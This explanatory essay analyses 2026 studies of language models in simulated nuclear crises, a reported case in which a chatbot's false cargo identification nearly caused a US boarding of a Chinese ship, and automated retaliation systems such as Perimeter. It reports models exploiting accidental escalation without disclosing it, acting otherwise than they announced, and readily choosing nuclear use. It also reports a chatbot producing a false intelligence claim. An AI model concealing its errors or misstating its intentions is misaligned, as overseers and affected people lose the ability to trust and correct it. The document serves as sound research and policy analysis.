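| 11 | Diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war | 3 to 100 |
| 5 | Nuclear signaling to one tactical nuclear strike | 125 to 450 |
| 4 | Strikes on homeland bases, then threats against cities | 575 to 950 |
| 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers | 1,000 |

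On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time as the other. The action did not have to match the announcement. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

At least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side reached 850, a threat to destroy cities. The 95 percent figure may slightly overstate how many games had nuclear attacks, because it includes the threats at 850 and 950, and three times a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The 95 percent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different measure, the share of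 games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all the games. But a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at 450 or above at most 11 percent of the time. Both can be true because an average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had an 11 percent chance of being at 450 or above, 97 percent of games would include at least one such action. Even at 2 percent per decision, nearly half of games would include one.

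No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. The scoring partly explains this, because a model automatically lost territory if it de-escalated and its opponent did not.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached 450 in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. On the last turn of one contest over mineral rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The deadline resembles the pressure on a president with ten minutes to decide, but a player in a game that ends at turn 15 doesn't face the later consequences of its last move. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from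 that of the story.

Nuclear use seldom made an opponent back down. In 28 cases, a model acted at 450 or above and the game continued. The opponent then lowered its own level in four of them, or 14 percent (elsewhere the paper gives 18 percent for the same threshold). With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 14 percent figure is wide, running from about 6 to 31 percent. Payne concludes that the models used nuclear weapons to gain ground and rarely deterred anyone with them. That describes this game fairly, but the game was decided by territory. A real leader who refused to back down would be risking cities, and deterrence relies on the fear of losing them.

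### A rule that made moves more severe

Payne's game included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the software could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation low, medium or high. Payne meant the rule to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action or technical failure. The model whose action was replaced was told that the move was unintended, but its opponent was shown only the move.

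The rule caused 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games, or about one for every seven turns. Two of the accidents ended in all-out nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below an attack on cities. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the software moved it up three steps. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

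The LessWrong critique objects that the accidents could only escalate, and that Payne included them in the totals for what models did. Both objections are sound. Real malfunctions can also stop a weapon from firing or an order from arriving. And the paper describes GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top of the ladder, then explains two paragraphs later that it never chose to. But the accident rule can still test how players respond to unintended escalation, as long as nobody mistakes its results for the models' choices.

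No model told its opponent that a move had been an accident, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 treated one accident as a chance to seem willing to escalate unpredictably. Payne suggests that models may have thought ambiguity helped them, or may have lacked the habit of explaining themselves. In the two games that ended in all-out war by accident, the models had no chance to explain.

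Payne also reports that models mistake their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. He calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. He supports the claim with quotations but doesn't count how often this happened, and one quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. After an accident by Claude, Gemini wrote that its opponent had exceeded its stated intentions "in four of the last five turns". Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 2 in 1,000, so Gemini was right that Claude had mostly exceeded them on purpose, though it may have misjudged the latest move.

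The chance that an unexpected escalation is an accident depends on how often the rival escalates deliberately beyond what it announced. Suppose a rival has an accident on 10 percent of its turns at nuclear levels, and on the rest deliberately exceeds its announcement 60 percent of the time, which is roughly Claude's record at high levels. When that rival next exceeds its announcement, the chance of an accident is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 16 percent, so an opponent of Claude was usually right to assume intent. If a more honest rival deliberately exceeds its announcements only 10 percent of the time, the chance rises to 53 percent, and assuming intent would be wrong about half the time. Researchers could test the models' judgment better by asking each one, after every surprising move, how likely an accident was, and comparing its answers with the true rate.

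One of Payne's scenarios is relevant to false alarms because its prompt told each side, before either had acted, that its rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. The prompt added that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In one of these games, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4. In another, Claude began by returning to its starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent", which resembles Perroots's reasoning in 1983. Claude went on to win that game. Because each result comes from a single game, the comparison shows that a model can doubt a warning but doesn't show how often models would.

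### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked language models single questions instead of running a game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The others covered arms control, efforts to stop other states' nuclear programs, and decisions about whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times, for about 380,000 responses.

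In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

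The models often disagreed with themselves.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The researchers used a setting that lets models vary their answers, and they shuffled the options before each run. The order made little difference in the escalation scenarios, so most of the disagreement probably came from randomness in how the models generate text. In a command post, advice could therefore depend on who happened to ask. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and five officers each ask it once, the chance that at least one receives that recommendation is about two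 in three.

Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

The country in the prompt affected the models' answers more than the added pressure did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. The added pressure came from sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. These sentences increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

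### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision to launch a nuclear strike. Nine models advised Alpha, the only nuclear-armed state in a contest over a fictional mineral. Nine rounds had taken place, Alpha had armed its weapons, and the model chose the last move. A launch would destroy the other country and win the game, with no possibility of retaliation. Each model faced each situation 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The models were told that the leadership expected a win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

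The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch, in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97, 90 | 93, 17 | 40, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90, 43 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10, 0 | 33, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 53, 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 100 | 100, 93 | 100, 97 |

The other four models launched in most runs whatever the language. Japanese affected only models that sometimes held back in English, and not all of those. The effect of other languages also varied by model. When Alpha was winning, French reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 percent to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 percent to 100 percent.

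Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs if it was given an English prompt and told to reason in English, but in 37 percent if it was given the same prompt and told to reason in Japanese. It launched in 80 percent with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, so the reasoning language mattered more than the prompt language. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects more of the memory of their victims, which is plausible but untested. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed to the main results.

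The original English prompt led to launches in 40 percent of runs. Adding only an instruction to think and write in English, which the model was presumably doing already, raised this to 93 percent. This may matter more to anyone who relies on such advice than the previous, more exotic result.

### What the models' choices depend on

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves.

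| Test | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no score to win | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Repeated turns, territory for the higher move | Level 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a last turn | Level 450 or above in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Orders to win, no retaliation possible | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

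The measures differ, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, the results vary too widely to support a general claim that language models choose to escalate. They do so readily when a game rewards it. In Touchent's game, launching was always the winning move, and there was no retaliation to deter it.

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached a similar view by experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the players wrote their own moves and set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times,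 and they say they do not know whether the menu or the stated goal explains why Payne's results differed. The answers that Jensen and colleagues collected suggest that the goal explains the difference, because a menu that included nuclear options rarely led to nuclear use.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look for the cause in models' training data. They argue that books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. A model trained on those texts has had little exposure to governments' private doubts. This could explain why models use coercion once they have something to gain, so it is compatible with League and Dawson's explanation.

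There is much stronger evidence that models' choices vary with things that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues found this variation using thousands of repeated questions, Touchent found it across languages, and Shrivastava's earlier work is consistent with these findings. An answer can reasonably change when the prompt involves a different country or a threat to a state's survival, but not when an identical prompt is run again.

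The claim that models mistake accidents for deliberate acts has the weakest support of the three. It comes from one study, which did not count the errors and in which assuming intent was often reasonable. There is better evidence that the models stayed silent about their own accidents. This is at least as worrying, because a government that relied on a model to draft its messages after a malfunction might never send the explanation that could calm its rival.

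### Objections and replies

One objection is that the models were only playing a part. Payne's prompts gave the leaders personalities, and Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates leave out those refusals, which are a kind of restraint. Payne replies that every model played both sides and that they behaved very differently under the same framing. This shows that the roles did not fully determine the models' behavior, but the same differences would appear if the prompt had made every model somewhat more aggressive.

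Fixed menus may also leave out the response a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all four subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, often diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two specialists matched 28 of these to the answer the model usually gave. Only one alternative involved nuclear weapons. The menu therefore distorts the results somewhat but does not seem to cause the nuclear threats.

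Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) reports the objection that no one dies in a simulation and that models may not understand stakes as people do. Payne treats this as part of the finding, because fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a system that writes about nuclear war without fear may lack that restraint. This reply is reasonable for a model that gives advice, but it does not help anyone who wants to use these games to predict what people would do. Panda and Reddie argue that people can learn almost nothing about human crises from games between models.

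The companies have since released newer models than any tested in the three studies, and the studies don't show how those models behave. Payne expected his results to become outdated quickly. The studies' methods should stay useful longer than their results, particularly running every question several times before describing a model's tendencies.

There is also no sign that any state lets a language model launch nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes it, and Jensen and colleagues reject the idea outright. They are concerned about models that shape the assessments and options a decision-maker receives. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 came from intelligence work of that kind. A person who reads a model's recommendation may ignore it, question it or give it too much weight. Jensen and colleagues identify how people respond to models as a subject for future research,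 and the simulations in which models play every part cannot measure it.

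## The false AI intelligence report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Armed forces use language models mostly to help people read and write, not to make a president's decisions as in a simulated crisis. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, this ordinary use nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN broke the story on September 18. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot.

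### From a manifest to a boarding party

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

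Commanders who received the report began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had produced the identification. They called off the interception, and the ship continued its voyage.

No public account explains why the officials looked again. The rules may have required someone to check the underlying intelligence before any boarding, in which case a safeguard worked as intended, though very late. If someone just had a doubt, the outcome depended on luck, much as it did on the stairway of the submarine B-59.

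### Who told CNN what

Everything known about the incident comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one news organization. Four people described it, but not all of them vouched for every part, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship because of the report | Four anonymous sources |
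| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other person |
| A chatbot had misidentified the cargo | CNN's sources, number unclear |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not establish this |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | CNN could not establish this |

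Four sources are reasonably good evidence that the episode took place, although they may all have learned about it from the same internal review. The description "entirely false" is harder to assess, because officials could have found that the chatbot had no basis for its answer without learning what was in the containers. Nobody outside the government can check either point. The many later articles repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it.

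The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, whose area covers the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. Later that day, a Pentagon spokesperson sent a statement to Boniello, who quoted it in *Shock Report Reveals US Military Almost Engaged Chinese Ship* (2026). The spokesperson declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". The spokesperson also said that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", though if CNN's sources are right, the verification in this case came after the aircraft had taken off.

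Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an inquiry a few days later. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. All three hold leading positions on committees that oversee defense or intelligence, but their letter cites "a public report" of the incident and offers no evidence of its own, so it does not corroborate CNN's report. By early December no inspector general was known to have published any findings.

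### How close was it to war?

Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. By contrast, The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident and could, in the wrong circumstances, have led to a broader conflict. Because officials caught the mistake in time, it calls the result "merely a misuse of resources".

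Several more things had to go wrong for this to lead to war. The boarding had to go ahead. Somebody had to be killed, or the Americans had to do something else that Beijing could not answer with just a protest. China then had to respond with force, and the two governments had to keep fighting even after Washington learned there were no nuclear parts on board.

Suppose, for illustration, that the boarding would certainly have gone ahead without the late check, that it had a 10 percent chance of causing deaths, that China had a 10 percent chance of responding to deaths with force, and that such a clash had a 20 percent chance of growing into a war. The chance of war would then have been 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. More pessimistic figures of 30, 30 and 50 percent give 4.5 percent. Even 1 in 500 is a terrible risk to take over a misread manifest, but neither result is high enough to say that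 the incident almost caused a war. The US military almost boarded a Chinese ship, as the sources with the most specific knowledge described.

American forces had boarded a ship over Chinese cargo not long before, without starting a war. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter post, cites a Wall Street Journal account of a raid in the Indian Ocean in late 2025. US special forces seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile program, then let the ship proceed. The comparison is imperfect because the raid took place before the war with Iran and the parts were apparently real, so Beijing had less reason to object publicly. China's leaders would have been in a harder position if armed Americans had searched a Chinese ship in wartime for nuclear parts that were not there.

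In the terms used for the earlier cases, a false alarm nearly led to inadvertent escalation. Commanders would have ordered the boarding deliberately, but for a false reason and without knowing how Beijing would respond. American threats of retaliation could not have prevented it, because the mistake was on the American side. Chinese threats might have made commanders check the report more carefully if they had seen the ship mainly as Chinese rather than as a supplier to Iran.

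Time pressure was also lower than in missile warning. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, and a president can still retaliate if it reaches port. There may still have been a deadline, since a ship close to an Iranian harbor would soon have been out of reach, but CNN did not say where this one was going. Commanders could probably have asked for the original intelligence before any aircraft took off.

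The reaction in China was restrained, though restraint was easier because the boarding did not happen. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted analysts in the state-run Global Times who treated the episode as a reason for the two countries to work together. Shen Yi of Fudan University wanted mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and said that neither side would have to share its algorithms or military models.

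### The *Yinhe*, 1993

The United States had made a very similar accusation 33 years earlier, without using AI. In July 1993, American officials told Beijing that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying two chemicals to Iran: thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which is used to make nerve agents. China denied it. US warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which could not get permission to dock and waited at sea for about three weeks. A Saudi team with American advisers then searched the ship at the port of Dammam, with Chinese officials taking part, and found neither chemical. Washington refused to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

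The *Yinhe* affair makes it difficult to blame the 2026 mistake on AI alone. Intelligence about cargo is often ambiguous because factories and weapons programs use many of the same chemicals and machine parts. The Americans also already suspected China of supplying Iran. The affair counts against the claim that a false accusation of this kind naturally leads to war, too. Chinese leaders were furious and the dispute lasted for weeks in public, but neither side fired a shot.

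But the 1993 dispute moved slowly, and diplomats handled it. The United States told China what it suspected, China had time to answer, and both accepted a search in a third country's port. In 2026 American forces were already preparing an armed boarding when they found the mistake, and the published accounts give no sign that anyone had raised the accusation with China first. China also had a far weaker navy in 1993, and the United States was not at war with the country the cargo was supposed to reach.

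### What the chatbot changed

One of CNN's sources, quoted by Brittiney V, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Without AI, an analyst would have had to read the manifest, look up the items, search the intercepts and write up the result. Each step takes time and gives the analyst another chance to notice that the evidence is weak. The chatbot did most of this work at once, and the analyst did not catch the error.

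AI also made a guess look like a finished intelligence report. Officers who receive a report in the standard format reasonably assume that somebody has weighed the sources. Schuler notes that the familiar layout apparently gave the analysis undue authority. The simulated attack of 1979 had fooled officers in a similar way, because it appeared on the screens that normally showed real warnings.

The most serious change was that readers could not see where the claim had come from. Suppose that 90 percent of ordinary intelligence reports are right about a ship's cargo, that unchecked chatbot answers are right half the time, and that 1 report in 20 is an unchecked chatbot answer in the usual format. The average report is then right 88 percent of the time, so commanders would hardly notice the change. But they would have 88 percent confidence in the chatbot's reports, when only 50 percent was justified.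 A line identifying the chatbot as the source of the cargo claim would have corrected this, and officials seem to have canceled the operation soon after they learned the source.

Combining sources can make this worse. If one chatbot interprets both public records and secret intercepts, a single misreading can make them appear to agree, which is another common-cause failure. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that analysts still need to check information against multiple sources. That is good advice if the sources are separate, although in the *Yinhe* case several sources were all wrong without a chatbot being involved.

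Much of the episode depended on human decisions rather than on AI. The analyst chose to ask the chatbot, accepted its answer and sent it on, which is consistent with experiments on automation bias. Other people decided that the report justified an armed boarding. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, so this analyst may not have been unusually careless.

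### The school in Minab

A deadlier intelligence failure happened on the first day of the same war, in late February 2026, when an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The missile killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to an NPR program archived by Stealth Edit Watch. Another estimate is that 120 children were killed.

Most of what is known about the investigators' findings comes from a Los Angeles Times report, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later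 reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

These were long-standing problems. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to it.

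It is less clear whether AI was a cause. The military was using Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The senators' letter refers to "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data", which implies that AI played a major part in the failure. But the two main faults that investigators reported, a missed note and unconnected databases, would have misled a planner without AI just as badly. The reported findings do not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target.

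AI could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a careful check takes one analyst two hours, checking them all would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Planners can do much of this checking before a war starts, and Central Command did review targets before the operation. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

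In both the Minab strike and the ship incident, commanders acted on a conclusion without seeing the evidence that would have disproved it. The strike was not a failure of deterrence, since the war had already begun, but it followed a human analyst's correct observation going unread for seven years. In the ship incident, a chatbot's false claim spread across the military and led it to launch aircraft before anyone checked the claim.

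Better software might have prevented the school strike. Some targeting specialists want software to check the target list automatically against public services such as Google Maps, and a person to review any mismatch. This is a narrow task, like the message checks NORAD added in 1980, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. A similar program might have compared the chatbot's description of the cargo with the manifest.

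### The push for speed and the rules for checking

In January 2026, before both incidents, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Its projects include AI for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another project is meant to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The argument for hurrying is that China or another rival might otherwise stay a step ahead in a war.

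The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require its systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and people to use appropriate judgment. The ship report did poorly on traceability, because its readers could not trace the central claim to a chatbot. But the principles do not specify who has to check what. CNN found that commands and intelligence agencies used different AI systems with different safety procedures, and that there was no single standard for verifying their output. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

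Local rules have some advantages. A unit that writes supply orders does not need the same checks as one that identifies nuclear cargo, and different systems are less likely to share a fault. But commands share intelligence reports. The report on the Chinese ship came from a Pacific command, while the ship was in the Middle East, so the people who acted on the report may have known little about how its author worked. They needed to know that it had passed some minimum check, wherever it was written.

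Some senior officers urged caution in public. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). His remarks appeared at the end of May, around the time of the ship incident or soon after, but nothing indicates that he was referring to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven program, told the Los Angeles Times after the school strike that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

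Other officials at Special Operations Command described a modest role for AI. Its top enlisted leader expected AI to take over administrative tasks, and its head of acquisition wanted it to reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks" without replacing anyone's judgment. Putting a finding into the standard format is among the most mundane tasks in intelligence work, yet that step made a chatbot's mistake look official. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told Congress about another clerical use during the Iran war, when his Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" to convert top secret intelligence to the lower secret classification within seconds so that they could share it with drone operators. This gets useful warnings to people who need them, but lowering a document's classification can also mean removing details about its sources that a skeptical reader would want to see.

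Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the US military is more cautious with new technology than the public assumes, because commanders want to avoid hitting the wrong target as well as to win. Her center studied an Army corps that used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. Needing fewer people is a strong reason to use AI, but some of the people it replaces might have asked where a claim came from.

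The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, just as the standards of 1993 did not keep human errors out of the intelligence on the *Yinhe*. A more realistic rule would require every report to identify the claims a model produced and link them to the original evidence. It would also require someone other than the author to read that evidence, which in the case of the ship was a cargo manifest, before armed forces move.

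## Automatic retaliation and promises of human control over launch

American commands have no common standard for checking intelligence that an AI model helped to write, but several governments have promised that people will stay in control of launching nuclear weapons. Most analysts consider this promise the bare minimum. A few think a machine able to retaliate without the national leadership could make war less likely.

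### The case for a machine that retaliates

A threat of retaliation is weak if an enemy believes it can kill the few people who can order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs an automatic system to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. If retaliation would follow whether or not the president survived, an attacker could not prevent it by killing the president.

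The same guarantee might also prevent accidents. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a war by mistake would be exactly as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real and *r* the probability that his country could still retaliate if he waited. If he fires, he starts a war by mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If he waits, an attack goes unanswered with probability *p* × (1 − *r*). Firing therefore looks better when *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). A leader whose country has a 50 percent chance of retaliating later will fire if he is more than 67 percent sure the warning is real. If that chance is 99 percent, he will fire only if he is more than 99 percent sure.

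This is an argument for assured retaliation, and automation is only one way to get it. A country whose submarines already give it a 90 percent chance of retaliating has a threshold of 91 percent, so automation could not make it much more patient. The argument is stronger for a state that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first few minutes of an attack, as Soviet leaders feared they would in the early 1980s.

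### Perimeter

The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, and the journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson later interviewed Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In their accounts, leaders had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then went through these steps:

1. Sensors looked for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
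2. If they detected explosions, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a while, it shut down, on the assumption that somebody was still in command.
3. If the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to a duty crew in a deep bunker.
4. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

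Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a version with no crew and rejected it. But the officers in the bunker could not have seen the explosions or spoken to the leadership, so they would have checked the machine's conclusions mostly against its own indicators. An officer in Petrov's position, by contrast, could ask other operators what they saw.

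The conditions were also less independent than they look. One accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion near Moscow might have set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same moment. Sagan found the same weakness in the bomber patrols over Thule, where a crash could have looked like the attack the patrol was there to report. The best protection was the first step, because the system did nothing until leaders switched it on. But they would have done that in a crisis, when other mishaps were also more likely.

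Such a system makes a country safer only if it prevents more mistaken launches than it causes. Suppose that a leader receives a serious false alarm once in 20 years, and would launch in response to 1 in 100 such alarms without the system but only 1 in 1,000 with it. The leader's mistaken launches then fall from one in 2,000 years to one in 20,000. For the country to be safer overall, the system itself must cause a mistaken launch less often than about once in 2,200 years.

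Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. There is little evidence for this beyond Yarynich's word, and no Soviet leader is known to have used Perimeter this way.

Perimeter could have made Soviet leaders more patient even while it was secret, because only they had to know about it. It could deter the United States only if American leaders knew about it too. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film based on *Red Alert*, an American bomber sets off a Soviet doomsday machine that Moscow has not yet announced. The real Soviet government did not announce Perimeter either, so the system could hardly have made Washington more cautious during its first eight years.

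In 2011, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces acknowledged that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, the former rocket officer who described the Soviet alert of 1983, said in 2018 that it still worked and that Russia had improved it. In summer 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Outsiders do not know what conditions Perimeter checks today, how much freedom its crews have, or whether it uses any modern AI.

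### Automated threats as a tool of coercion

Schwartz and Horowitz accept that Perimeter was defensive, but warn that a state could use the same idea for conquest. They imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Such threats usually aren't credible, because carrying one out would invite nuclear retaliation and break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Automation could make the threat more believable by removing the leader's choice over whether to carry it out. Herman Kahn compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

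Survey experiments tested the idea on British members of parliament and the British public. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat against countries, including Britain, that came to Estonia's aid. The experiments varied how Russia would carry out the threat. When a machine would carry it out, respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down.

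The elite sample is a strength, since legislators might influence such a decision. But respondents learned from the survey that the threat was automated, whereas a real government would have to rely on Moscow's claim. A leader could easily lie about the software, claiming to have given up control while keeping an off switch. The crisis was also hypothetical, and people who would back down in a survey might not do so with allied troops already fighting.

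Even if the finding holds, it weakens the view that automation keeps the peace, because it suggests that automated threats can help an aggressor as much as a defender. If both sides adopted them, each would be relying on the other to stop first.

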